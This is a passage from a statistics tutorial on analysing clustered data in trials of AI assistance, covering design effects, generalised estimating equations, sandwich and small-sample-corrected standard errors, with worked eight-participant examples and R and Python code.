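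The 397 in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which for this kind of test is the number of observations minus two. The analysis therefore treats 399 conversations as independent observations. But Bowman and colleagues assigned only five people to the exam questions, and dropped one who scored 84% without the AI, while the others averaged 57%. The remaining four each answered 100 questions with the model's help, which makes 400 conversations, so the 399 almost certainly came from those four people.

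The design effect that would remove significance is the squared test statistic divided by the squared threshold for p = 0.05. For the difference in messages, this is (2.51 / 1.97)² ≈ 1.6. The second result uses a chi-squared statistic, which is already on a squared scale, so the corresponding value is only 4.15 / 3.84 ≈ 1.1.

With about 100 conversations per person, small correlations can produce factors of this size. By Cameron and Miller's formula, the design effect reaches 1.6 if conversation length and accuracy both have an intraclass correlation of about 0.08, and 1.1 if both are about 0.03. The real correlations may be lower than 0.08. Bowman and colleagues report that conversation length varied only modestly between participants, and all four scored above 71% with the model's help. Removing the strongest participant also made the group more alike.

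The conversations are also clustered by question, because all four people answered the same 100 questions, and a hard question may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. If conversations about the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.3 for both length and accuracy, this clustering alone would give a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.27. The chi-squared result would then no longer be significant, but the other result still would be.

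A replication by the original team with a stronger model helps to settle whether the pattern was due to chance. Recchia and colleagues analyse it in the extended version of their paper. The difference in messages was larger in the replication (3.61 against 5.80, t(398) = 4.82), and the design effect would have to be about 6 to remove its significance. Neither dataset showed such a pattern on a second task, reading comprehension.

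The link between long conversations and wrong answers on exam questions is therefore probably real for these participants, but it is much less certain to hold for people in general. The calculations above assume that the link is equally strong in everyone, and the original data, with only four people, provide very little evidence of how much it varies.

### A trial in which clustering hardly matters

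The design effect can also be close to 1. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, randomised in 194 pairs. All of them had access to Microsoft Copilot. Pairs in the treatment arm followed a set procedure for writing a document together with the AI, then received training that presented the AI as a "thought partner". Pairs in the control arm used the AI however they liked and received standard training.

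After the training, each employee was supposed to write another document alone. Many didn't submit one, which left 210 documents from 155 pairs. The intraclass correlation within pairs was 0.14, higher than in the 100-person example. But the average pair supplied only 210 / 155 ≈ 1.35 documents, so the design effect was 1 + 0.35 × 0.14 ≈ 1.05. The 210 documents therefore carried about as much information as 200 independent ones, and a naive standard error would have been only about 2.5% too small.

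That figure uses the average cluster size, which slightly understates the design effect when clusters differ in size. Cameron and Miller's correction replaces *m* − 1 with the average size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. Here 55 pairs supplied two documents and 100 supplied one, which raises the design effect to about 1.07. The naive test's false-positive rate would still be under 6%. Farach and colleagues used standard errors that allowed for the pairs anyway. The treatment arm averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the control arm 17.3, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.22).

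Documents in this trial were clustered by session as well as by pair. The whole control arm worked in the morning and the treatment arm in the afternoon, so everyone in an arm shared a time of day and any technical trouble during that session. Each session produced about 105 documents on average. If documents from the same session had an intraclass correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be about 1 + 104 × 0.01 ≈ 2. With one session per arm, it is impossible to estimate that correlation from the data or to separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the session.

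Farach and colleagues acknowledge this. The treatment arm did much worse on the document that pairs wrote together, and they point out that the gap was roughly three times the largest time-of-day effects in psychological research. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap doesn't rule out other differences between the sessions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of team members who exchange strategies. These teams form clusters in the same way, so an analyst who groups responses by participant but ignores the teams would still get standard errors that are too small.

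### The history of the mistake and how common it is

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, building on earlier work, including some by Jerome Cornfield in 1951. Survey researchers often question several people from the same household or district, and they needed to know how much precision they lost by doing so. In 1978 Cornfield applied the idea to medical trials, and called it an exercise in self-deception to randomise whole groups and then analyse the results as if individuals had been randomised.

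Other fields came to the problem separately. In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named it "pseudoreplication", a term still common in biology. Economists often call the design effect the Moulton factor, after Brent Moulton. In a 1990 paper that Cameron and Miller describe, Moulton studied the earnings of 18,946 Americans, using predictors that were the same for everyone in a state. The intraclass correlation within states was only 0.032, but there were on average 387 people per state, so the design effect was about 13.3 and the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the naive ones.

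The mistake remains common in published research. In a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Lazic found it in 12% of papers and suspected it in another 36%. *The Importance of Testing Multiple Environmental Factors in Legume–Insect Research* cites a review that found it in 49 of 110 studies of climate change. Trials that randomise whole groups do better, perhaps because their clusters are obvious. In a review of 99 such trials, *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that 14 reported no adjustment for clustering. Another 50 adjusted for it but had fewer than 40 clusters and did not report the extra correction needed with so few.

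Repeated measurements from one person are easier to overlook. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide to mistakes in obesity and nutrition research, describes a trial of vitamin E for nerve damage in which researchers measured each participant's left and right limbs and analysed the two sets of measurements as independent.

The ecologists Davies and Gray (2015) argue in *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn* that reviewers have become too quick to object to pseudoreplication, and that this can hold back useful work on events researchers cannot repeat, such as a wildfire at a single site. Their argument is weak for an online trial of AI assistance, where researchers can recruit more participants and can usually correct the analysis with data they already have.

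None of these surveys covers AI trials, so we can't use them to estimate how common the mistake is in such trials. But they suggest that readers will often be unable to check whether a trial contains it. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* examined animal studies that treated pregnant mothers and measured the effects on their offspring. It found pseudoreplication in 46% of them and valid replication in 22%. The other 32% gave too little information to tell.

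## How generalised estimating equations work, step by step

*Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models* (Liang and Zeger, 1986) introduced GEE for studies that measure the same people repeatedly. Its example is a study that records the severity of children's respiratory disease every three months for 18 months, along with their nutrition and family income. The researchers want to know how disease depends on nutrition. Their analysis has to account for the correlation between each child's measurements, even though they aren't interested in the correlation itself.

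Good methods already existed for outcomes that follow a normal distribution. Right-or-wrong outcomes were harder because twenty answers from one participant can form 2²⁰ patterns, more than a million, and a full probability model has to assign a probability to each. Liang and Zeger avoided this by modelling only the average outcome. The analyst guesses how the responses are correlated, uses the guess to weight the data, and then calculates a standard error that stays valid even if the guess is wrong.

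A trial with eight participants who each answer ten questions is small enough to work through by hand. The four without an AI get 2, 4, 6 and 8 right, and the four with an AI get 5, 7, 8 and 10 right. That is 20 out of 40 (50%) against 30 out of 40 (75%), a gain of 25 percentage points. The naive standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.105, or 10.5 points, and the naive p-value is 0.017.

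### The model for the average

Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be participant *i*'s result on question *j*, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is μᵢⱼ, the probability of a right answer across all people in the same situation. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the participant had the AI for that question and 0 if not. The model is

*g*(μᵢⱼ) = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢⱼ.

The link function *g* sets the scale on which the AI's effect is measured. With the identity link, *g*(μ) is μ, so β₀ is the average without the AI (0.50 in the example) and β₁ is the gain (0.25).

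This model describes how the average changes when people have the AI, which is usually what a trial is designed to estimate. It contains no term for an individual's ability. Analysts can add other predictors, such as a participant's experience.

### The variance function and the working correlation

GEE also needs an assumed variance function, *v*(μ), which describes how much responses vary around their expected value, μ. For right-or-wrong answers it is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 when μ is 50% and 0.1875 when μ is 75%. For an outcome such as minutes taken, analysts often assume a constant variance.

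The working correlation is the analyst's guess at how one participant's responses are correlated. There are four common choices.

| Working correlation | Assumed correlation between two responses from one participant | Correlations to estimate with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0 |
| Exchangeable | the same value, α, for every pair | 1 |
| Autoregressive | α for neighbouring responses, α² for those two apart, α³ for those three apart | 1 |
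| Unstructured | a separate value for each pair | 190 |

The exchangeable form fits most quizzes, because a participant's general ability affects all of their answers. Under this form, α is the intraclass correlation that remains after accounting for the arm. The autoregressive form suits repeated measurements of something that drifts, such as a patient's daily pain, where Monday's pain resembles Tuesday's more than Friday's. It makes little sense for unrelated questions in random order.

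An unstructured correlation makes the fewest assumptions, but 100 participants provide too little data to estimate its 190 correlations well. Liang and Zeger consider this form useful only with few measurement times. Højsgaard, Halekoh and Yan (2025) warn in *Package {geepack}*, the manual for an R package that fits GEE, that using this form may crash R.

### The estimating equation

The variance function and the working correlation combine to give each participant a working covariance matrix, *V*ᵢ, a square table with one row and one column per question. The diagonal holds the variances, and every other entry is the assumed correlation between two responses multiplied by the square root of the product of their variances. For an unassisted participant in the example, with an exchangeable α of 0.10, the diagonal entries are 0.25 and all the others are 0.025.

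In the notation of *Doubly Robust Quadratic Inference Functions for Causal Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026), the estimating equation is

Σᵢ *D*ᵢᵀ *V*ᵢ⁻¹ (*Y*ᵢ − μᵢ) = 0.

- *Y*ᵢ − μᵢ is the list of participant *i*'s residuals, the gaps between actual and expected results.
- *V*ᵢ⁻¹ is the inverse of the working covariance matrix. It acts as a set of weights, giving less weight to noisy responses and to responses that largely repeat one another.
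- *D*ᵢ records how much each expected result changes when β₀ or β₁ changes. The raised T means that its rows and columns trade places.

The software looks for the values of β₀ and β₁ at which the weighted residuals of all participants add up to zero.

For a trial that compares two separate arms, with no other predictors, this reduces to something much simpler. If participant *i* answers *n*ᵢ questions and gets *S*ᵢ right, then with an exchangeable correlation the average μ in one arm solves

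Σᵢ (*S*ᵢ − *n*ᵢμ) / (1 + (*n*ᵢ − 1)α) = 0.

The divisor is the design effect for someone who gives *n*ᵢ responses. Everyone in the example answers ten questions, so the divisor is the same for all participants and cancels. The control arm's equation becomes 20 − 40μ = 0, so μ is 50%, and the assisted arm's becomes 30 − 40μ = 0, so μ is 75%. The estimated gain is 25 percentage points whatever the value of α. When everyone in an arm answers the same number of questions, choosing between an independence and an exchangeable working correlation does not change the estimate.

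### Estimating the correlation

To estimate α, the software needs the residuals. But the residuals depend on the estimated averages, which can themselves depend on α. Liang and Zeger's solution is to alternate between the two:

1. Assume independence and solve for the averages.
2. Calculate the residuals, and estimate α from how similar they are within participants.
3. Recalculate the weights with the new α and solve for the averages again.
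4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the control arm, the expected score is 5, so the four participants' residuals total −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squares of these totals sum to 20. If the responses were independent, the sum would be about 40 × 0.25 = 10. The excess of 10 comes from the 4 × 10 × 9 = 360 products of residuals from two different responses by the same person. The average covariance is therefore 10 / 360 ≈ 0.028, and dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives a correlation of about 0.11.

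The assisted arm's expected score is 7.5, so its participants' scores differ from it by −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The squares of these differences sum to 13, compared with 7.5 under independence, which gives a correlation of about 0.08. Averaging the two arms gives an α of about 0.096, though programs use slightly different divisors. The next round changes nothing, because all participants still have equal weight.

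The iteration affects the estimate when clusters differ in size. *Statistical Analysis of Correlated Data Using Generalized Estimating Equations* (Hanley, Negassa and colleagues, 2003) works through an example with two households, one where none of the three people has a positive result and one where four of the five do. With equal weights, the estimated proportion is 4/8, or 50%. The iteration settles at a correlation of 0.45, so each person in the small household gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.45) ≈ 0.53 and each person in the large one gets 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.45) ≈ 0.36. The estimate falls to 42%, close to the 40% obtained by averaging the two households' rates.

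### The sandwich variance

The cluster-robust standard error comes from the formula

variance of the estimates = *B*⁻¹ *M* *B*⁻¹, where

*B* = Σᵢ *D*ᵢᵀ *V*ᵢ⁻¹ *D*ᵢ

*M* = Σᵢ *D*ᵢᵀ *V*ᵢ⁻¹ (*Y*ᵢ − μᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ *V*ᵢ⁻¹ *D*ᵢ.

Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator because *M* sits between two copies of *B*⁻¹. *M* measures how much the participants' contributions to the estimating equation vary, and *B*⁻¹ converts that variation into the units of the coefficients. To calculate *M*, we add up each participant's weighted residuals and then square the total. If a participant's residuals tend to have the same sign, their total is large, and squaring it captures the correlation without our having to model it.

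In the example, the calculation needs only one total per participant.

| Arm | Correct out of 10 | Expected | Residual total | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Without the AI | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Without the AI | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the AI | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| With the AI | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| With the AI | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| With the AI | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
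| With the AI | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Each arm's variance is the sum of its squares divided by the square of its number of responses:

- without the AI: 20 / 40² = 0.0125
- with the AI: 13 / 40² ≈ 0.0081.

The standard error of the gain is √(0.0125 + 0.0081) ≈ 0.144, or 14.4 points. The p-value is 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 53 points. The naive analysis squares each of the 80 residuals before adding them, which gives sums of 10 and 7.5 instead of 20 and 13. Its standard error is therefore only 10.5 points.

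Eight participants are too few for this formula to be reliable. Even the 14.4 is probably too small, and a real analysis would need a correction for the small number of clusters.

Software can also report a model-based standard error, which assumes that the working correlation is right. In the eight-person trial, this is 10.5 × √(1 + 9 × 0.096) ≈ 14.3 points with an exchangeable correlation, very close to the robust standard error. With working independence, it is the naive 10.5 points. Hanley and colleagues treat close agreement between the model-based and robust standard errors as a sign that the assumed correlation is reasonable. In their data on 90 Mexican children from 34 households, the two standard errors for the proportion of short children were 7.0 and 7.2 percentage points.

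### What a wrong working correlation costs

The estimating equation sets a weighted sum of residuals to zero. If the model for the average is right, every residual has an average of zero at the true values of β₀ and β₁, and multiplying it by a poorly chosen weight doesn't change that. The estimate is therefore consistent even if the working correlation is wrong, meaning it gets closer to the true value as the number of participants grows.

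Poor weights make the estimate less precise, meaning it varies more from trial to trial, because some participants influence the result more than they should. The sandwich formula estimates this variation from the actual differences between participants, so the robust standard error stays valid if there are enough participants to measure those differences well. The *geepack manual* advises that GEE works best with relatively many, relatively small clusters.

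Liang and Zeger calculated the efficiency of different working correlations for a predictor that rises over ten measurements per person. Efficiency is the variance under the correct working correlation divided by the variance under the chosen one. When the true correlation was exchangeable, assuming independence gave an efficiency of 0.99, even with a correlation of 0.7 between responses. Assuming an autoregressive form instead gave an efficiency of 0.72, so a study using it would need about 39% more participants for the same precision.

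Assuming independence was less efficient when people supplied different numbers of measurements. With one to eight per person, its efficiency fell to 0.82, which makes the standard error about 10% larger. This is the main argument for assuming an exchangeable correlation instead.

Statisticians disagree about how much effort to put into matching the true correlation. *ClusterBootstrap*, which describes an R package for data of this kind, cites some studies in which a closer match gives more precise estimates and others in which simple forms often do better. *Multilevel Primary Aim Analyses of Clustered SMARTs* (2025), a paper on trials that randomise groups of people at more than one stage, found in simulations that a closer match could improve precision, but that a complex working model made little difference when the true pattern was simple.

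In a parallel trial where everyone answers the same 20 questions, independence and exchangeable working correlations give the same estimate and the same robust standard error, so independence is a sensible default. Geepack can compare working correlations using a score called QIC, but researchers are better off choosing the working correlation before they see the data.

### When participants answer different numbers of questions

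If participants answer different numbers of questions, an exchangeable correlation changes the weight each participant gets. Suppose the best unassisted participant in the eight-person trial answers 30 questions instead of ten, and again gets 80% right. The control arm now has 36 right answers out of 60.

With working independence, every response counts equally and the average is 60%. If instead every participant counts equally, it is still 50%. With an exchangeable correlation of 0.10, the weights are

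- ten questions: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.10) ≈ 5.3 per participant
- 30 questions: 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.10) ≈ 7.7 per participant.

The person who answered three times as many questions gets about one and a half times the weight, and the average is 53%. With a correlation of 0.30, it would be 51%. The estimated gain from the AI is 15 percentage points if answers are treated as independent, 22 with the exchangeable correlation of 0.10, and 25 if participants count equally.

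If the number of questions answered were unrelated to ability and to the AI's effect, all three methods would estimate the same true value, and the exchangeable weights would usually be the most precise. Here, the best participant also answered the most questions. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, call this informative cluster size and note that standard GEE assumes it is absent. When it is present, the exchangeable estimate falls somewhere between the average over responses and the average over participants, at a point that depends on α, and this quantity seems unlikely to be useful.

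It is better to choose the estimand first and let it determine the weights. Under working independence, an unweighted analysis gives the average over responses, while weighting each response by 1 / *n*ᵢ gives the average over participants. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, and statisticians have a formal test based on it.

*Saturation in G* (2026) proposes a more elaborate approach for trials that randomise whole clusters. The analyst includes cluster size in the regression, predicts every outcome under both conditions, and averages the predictions as the estimand requires. The GEE version is consistent only if at least one of several further conditions holds, such as working independence. None of these weights corrects for participants skipping questions because they would have got them wrong.

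### When AI use varies within a participant

The claim that a wrong working correlation does no harm to the estimate has an exception, which Pepe and Anderson pointed out in 1994. It concerns predictors that change from one response to the next. For a participant who answers *m* questions, an exchangeable correlation is safe only if

E(*Y*ᵢⱼ | *x*ᵢ₁, …, *x*ᵢₘ) = E(*Y*ᵢⱼ | *x*ᵢⱼ),

where E(… | …) means the expected value of the first quantity given the others. In words, once we know whether a participant had the AI on this question, knowing whether they had it on the others must not help to predict their answer. *A Note on Marginal Linear Regression with Correlated Response Data* calls this an "important yet implicit assumption" of the method.

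When *V*ᵢ has entries off the diagonal, the condition is needed because the weights make the estimating equation multiply the residual on one question by the predictor on another. Those products average to zero only if the condition holds. Working independence has no such products, so it doesn't need the condition. In a parallel trial the condition holds automatically, because a participant who has the AI on one question has it on all of them.

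The earlier example of physicians who choose when to open a useless chatbot violates the condition. Careful physicians open it more often, so a physician who used it on most other cases will probably do well on this one too. Work done with the AI averages 66 points, and work without it averages 54.

Working independence estimates that gap of 12 points. With ten cases per physician, an exchangeable correlation of 0.10 gives 7 points and one of 0.30 gives about 3. These figures happen to be closer to the AI's true effect of zero, because the exchangeable weights rely more on comparisons within a physician, but they match neither the real gap nor the real effect. An analyst who wants a comparison within physicians should make it explicitly, for example by giving each physician a separate intercept.

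The danger is smaller in designs that randomise which questions come with the AI, which Wang and Baiocchi call interleaved. If everyone has the AI on exactly ten of 20 questions, independence and exchangeable working correlations give the same estimate. If each question is randomised separately, the number of questions with the AI varies between people, and carryover can violate the condition. Even so, if having the AI on one question raised the score on the next by 4 points, an exchangeable correlation of 0.10 would shift the estimate by only about 0.1 points.

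*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) illustrates this issue. It examines which features of an AI tutor's reply to a confused student are associated with understanding in the next turn. It clearly reports using GEE with a logit link, an exchangeable working correlation and users as clusters. But the features change from reply to reply, and an earlier reply could easily affect how a student copes later. Refitting the model with working independence would be a simple check.

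### Percentage points, ratios and odds

The link function determines what β₁ means. With the identity link, β₁ is a difference in percentage points. With the log link, *g*(μ) = log(μ), β₁ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two percentages. With the logit link, *g*(μ) = log(μ / (1 − μ)), β₁ is the logarithm of the odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they are 1 at 50% and 3 at 75%.

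The table shows the eight-person trial under each link, with uncorrected robust standard errors.

| Link | Effect of the AI | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | +25 percentage points | −3 to 53 | 0.08 |
| Log | 1.5 times as many right answers | 0.91 to 2.47 | 0.11 |
| Logit | odds ratio of 3.0 | 0.83 to 10.9 | 0.09 |

The p-values differ on identical data because each test treats the estimate as roughly normal on a different scale. They would usually be closer in a larger trial. A result near 0.05 could still fall on either side of it depending on the link, which is a reason to choose the link in advance.

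The difference in percentage points is the easiest to understand. A rise from 50% to 75% correct gives an odds ratio of 3, which readers may take to mean that people with the AI were three times as likely to be right, when they were only 1.5 times as likely. The ratio of percentages can make a small effect sound large, since a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate.

The identity link has a weakness when the model includes other predictors, because it can predict a success rate below 0% or above 100%. The logit link cannot. Analysts who prefer it can still report percentage points in three steps:

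1. Use the fitted model to predict every response as if everybody had the AI, and average the predictions.
2. Do the same as if nobody had it.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

Statisticians call this standardisation or g-computation. In the eight-person trial it gives 75% − 50% = 25 points. The delta method, which converts a standard error from one scale to another, gives a standard error of 14.4 points, the same as before.

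Very easy tasks cause a different problem. If all four assisted participants had scored 10 out of 10, their odds would be infinite and the logit model would have no finite estimate. *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization* (2026) tests a modified form of GEE on data like this. The identity link would still give a gain of 50 points, but every residual in the assisted arm would be zero, so the sandwich formula would give that arm's 100% a standard error of zero.

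### Fitting the model in R and Python

The data need one row per response, with a column that identifies the participant. In R, this code builds the eight-person trial and analyses it with geepack:

```r
library(geepack)
scores <- c(2, 4, 6, 8, 5, 7, 8, 10)
d <- data.frame(
  participant = rep(1:8, each = 10),
  ai          = rep(c(0, 1), each = 40),
  correct     = unlist(lapply(scores,
                  function(s) rep(c(1, 0), c(s, 10 - s))))
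)
d <- d[order(d$participant), ]
fit <- geeglm(correct ~ ai, id = participant, data = d,
              family = gaussian, corstr = "independence")
summary(fit)
```

In Python, the equivalent code uses the statsmodels library:

```python
import pandas as pd
import statsmodels.api as sm
import statsmodels.formula.api as smf

scores = [2, 4, 6, 8, 5, 7, 8, 10]
rows = [(i, int(i >= 4), int(q < s))
        for i, s in enumerate(scores) for q in range(10)]
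d = pd.DataFrame(rows, columns=["participant", "ai", "correct"])

fit = smf.gee("correct ~ ai", "participant", d,
              family=sm.families.Gaussian(),
              cov_struct=sm.cov_struct.Independence()).fit()
print(fit.summary())
```

Both should give a coefficient of 0.25 for the AI and a robust standard error of 0.144. The Gaussian family can be used for right-or-wrong answers because in GEE it only sets a constant variance and the identity link, and the robust standard error does not require normal data. Replacing the Gaussian family with `binomial` in R or `sm.families.Binomial()` in Python gives a logit link. For an exchangeable correlation, the options are `corstr = "exchangeable"` in R and `sm.cov_struct.Exchangeable()` in Python.

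Stata will give a slightly larger standard error. According to the statsmodels documentation, Stata multiplies the robust standard error by √(*N* / (*N* − *g*)), where *N* is the number of responses and *g* is the average number per cluster. In the example, this factor is √(80 / 70) ≈ 1.07, which raises the standard error from 14.4 to 15.4 points. With 100 participants, the increase would be about half a percent.

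### Common mistakes

Most errors with GEE leave the estimate at 25 points and change only the standard error, so nothing in the output looks wrong.

| What the analyst did | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|
| Correct analysis, without a correction for few clusters | 14.4 points |
| Used the row number as the cluster | 10.5 points |
| Used geepack on rows sorted by question instead of by participant | 10.5 points |
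| Used model-based standard errors with working independence | 10.5 points |
| Used statsmodels with participant numbers that restart at 1 in each arm | 2.5 points |

The last mistake, using the same participant numbers in both arms, is the most damaging. Statsmodels groups rows by label, so it treats participant 1 in the control arm and participant 1 in the assisted arm as the same person. If the numbers happen to follow the order of scores in both arms, the two weakest people form one cluster and the two strongest form another. The software then calculates the standard error as if differences in ability cancelled within each cluster. With the numbers reversed in one arm, the standard error would be 20.2 points instead. Giving every participant a unique number across the whole trial prevents this. This is easy to check because the number of clusters in the output should equal the number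 of participants.

Geepack needs rows sorted by participant because it starts a new cluster whenever the participant number changes from one row to the next. If the rows list all eight people's answers to question 1, then all eight answers to question 2, geepack treats every response as its own cluster. It has warned about unsorted data since December 2019, according to its change log on R-universe, a site that hosts R packages, so older scripts may have run without any warning. Statsmodels doesn't depend on row order.

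Both packages report robust standard errors by default. In statsmodels, setting `cov_type` to "naive" gives the model-based ones instead, and the printed summary shows which type was used. *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE* likewise found, in simulations with right-or-wrong outcomes, that model-based standard errors were unreliable when the working correlation was incorrect.

In a trial that assigns whole teams to an arm, the cluster variable should identify the team. The analyst does not need to model the participants inside each team separately, because the sandwich formula allows for any pattern of correlation within a cluster. The formula assumes that different clusters are independent, and it treats the questions as fixed. The 14.4 points therefore describe how the gain might vary if new people answered the same ten questions, but not how it might vary with different questions.

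## What to do when there are few participants

The sandwich formula measures how much participants differ from one another, which it does badly when there are few of them. In the eight-person trial, it gave the gain of 25 percentage points a standard error of 14.4 points, which is too small. Real trials can be about this size. Anthropic's 2025 trial on biological risk had eight participants, and METR's trial of AI coding tools had 16 developers.

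### Why the standard error comes out too small

Ideally, the formula would use each participant's distance from the true average, but that is unknown, so it uses the sample average instead. Each participant's score pulls the sample average towards itself. The weakest of the four unassisted participants scored 2, which is 4 below the other three's average of 6. Including that score lowers the arm's average to 5, so the participant's residual is only −3.

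In an arm of *k* participants who answer equally many questions, squared residuals average only (1 − 1/*k*) times the true variance. With four participants this factor is three quarters, which makes the standard error about 13% too small, compared with about 1% for 50 participants.

A standard error calculated from few people also varies a lot from trial to trial. When it happens to be very small, an ordinary gap between the arms looks significant. The *t* distribution allows for this by having heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of participants minus two. With 6 degrees of freedom, an estimate must be 2.45 standard errors from zero to reach p = 0.05, rather than the 1.96 required under the normal distribution.

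### False positives and the rule of 40 to 50

The table shows how often a test at the 5% level finds an effect that isn't there. The calculation assumes two arms of equal size, where participants' average scores are normally distributed with the same variance in both.

| Participants in total | Uncorrected sandwich | Standard error corrected for small residuals, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
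| 6 | 18.5% | 12% |
| 8 | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 8% | 6.6% |
| 40 | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 5.3% |

With both the correction and the *t* distribution, the rate is 5% in every row.

Two simulation studies found that uncorrected GEE gives more false positives when there are fewer clusters. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* simulated 50,000 trials for each setting and found false positives 18.5% of the time with six clusters and still about 6% with 70. An earlier simulation that it cites found over 40% with four clusters and 7% with 40.

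Results like these are the basis for the common advice to have at least 40 to 50 clusters before using GEE without a correction. Economists have a similar rule of 50, or 42. *Cluster-Robust Inference* traces the 42 to a textbook by Angrist and Pischke, describes it as partly a joke, and rejects any such threshold. Twenty clusters can be enough in favourable cases and 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones, because reliability also depends on how evenly the clusters contribute.

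The correction can change a trial's conclusion. *Increased risk of type I errors* reanalysed a trial that compared two blood transfusion policies in 936 patients from only six clusters. Patients under the stricter policy received 0.7 fewer units of blood on average. Uncorrected GEE gave a p-value of 0.01 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 fewer units to 0.2 fewer. With a correction, the p-value was 0.15 and the interval was from 1.8 fewer units to 0.4 more.

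### Correcting the residuals

The usual corrections enlarge the residuals before the formula squares them, by dividing each one by a power of 1 − *h*. Here *h* is the participant's leverage, the share of the fitted average that comes from their own data. In the eight-person trial everyone's leverage is 1/4. Afiaz and Rahman (2026), in *Overstuffed sandwiches and separation anxiety*, write two of the best-known corrections in this form, with a power of 1/2 for Kauermann and Carroll's and a power of 1 for Mancl and DeRouen's.

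Mancl and DeRouen's correction divides the weakest unassisted participant's residual of −3 by 0.75, giving −4, which is the distance from the average of the other three. The square of this distance averages 4/3 of the true variance, because the average of three people has its own sampling error. Kauermann and Carroll's correction divides by √0.75 instead, giving about −3.46. Squared residuals corrected this way average exactly the true variance when arms are balanced, as they are here.

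In the eight-person trial the standard error therefore rises to

- 14.4 / √0.75 ≈ 16.6 points with Kauermann and Carroll's correction, for a p-value of 0.18 on 6 degrees of freedom
- 14.4 / 0.75 ≈ 19.1 points with Mancl and DeRouen's, for a p-value of 0.24.

The first of these is the same as an ordinary *t*-test on the eight participants' averages. The unassisted averages are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a sample variance of 0.0667. The assisted averages are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, with a sample variance of 0.0433. The standard error of the difference is √(0.0667 / 4 + 0.0433 / 4) ≈ 0.166, again 16.6 points, with 6 degrees of freedom. The 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to 66 points.

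A reader can often make this correction to a published result by hand. For two equal arms, *Missing binary outcomes under covariate dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials* (2016) describes multiplying the sandwich standard error by √(*k* / (*k* − 1)), where *k* is the number of clusters per arm, and using a *t* distribution with 2*k* − 2 degrees of freedom. With 50 participants per arm, the multiplication adds only 1% to the standard error, so there is little reason to leave the correction out.

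Fay and Graubard's correction works on each coefficient separately and caps the leverage, usually at 0.75, so that no participant's contribution can grow without limit. In the eight-person trial it gives a standard error of 17.5 points and a p-value of 0.20. Oddly, the result depends on how the analyst codes the arms. If 1 stands for working without the AI instead of with it, the standard error becomes 18.0 points, while the results of the other two corrections stay the same.

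*Getting it right* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared these corrections for right-or-wrong outcomes in 300 simulated settings with 10 to 50 clusters. Kauermann and Carroll's correction usually had the least bias, while the others tended to be too strict, which reduces power. In the idealised eight-person case, Mancl and DeRouen's correction with a *t* distribution would give false positives only 3% of the time.

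The main exception was when few people had the outcome and the intraclass correlation was 0.05 or more. Kauermann and Carroll's correction could then be too lenient with a log link, and Sun and colleagues recommend a stricter one. This problem could arise in a trial of tasks so hard that few participants complete them. Kauermann and Carroll's correction performed better in models of percentage-point differences that assume a constant variance.

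Li and Redden found in simulations that Fay and Graubard's correction worked better for odds ratios when cluster sizes varied widely, but Sun and colleagues later found little sign of that advantage for risk ratios and percentage-point differences.

### CR2 and Satterthwaite degrees of freedom

Another widely used estimator, CR2, adjusts the variance estimate to be exactly unbiased under a working model of the errors, such as equal variances and no correlation. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, place it between a simple multiplier based on the total number of clusters, which corrects too little, and an estimator close to Mancl and DeRouen's, which corrects too much. If the working model is wrong, some bias remains, but in simulations they review, it was much smaller than without the adjustment. The working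 model also matters less as the number of clusters grows.

In the eight-person trial, CR2 gives the same standard error, 16.6 points, as Kauermann and Carroll's correction. Its advantage is that analysts usually pair it with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, which estimate how reliable the standard error is from the layout of the trial. Four participants in each arm give 6 degrees of freedom. If two had the AI and six did not, subtracting two from the number of participants would still give 6, but the Satterthwaite method would give only 1.7, because the variance in the smaller arm would be estimated from only two people. The estimated effect would then have to be about 5 standard errors from zero to be significant.

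Farach and colleagues used CR2 in their trial at Gap, clustering by pair, although with 155 pairs it would have made little difference. In R, this code applies it to the eight-person data set built earlier:

```r
library(clubSandwich)
fit <- lm(correct ~ ai, data = d)
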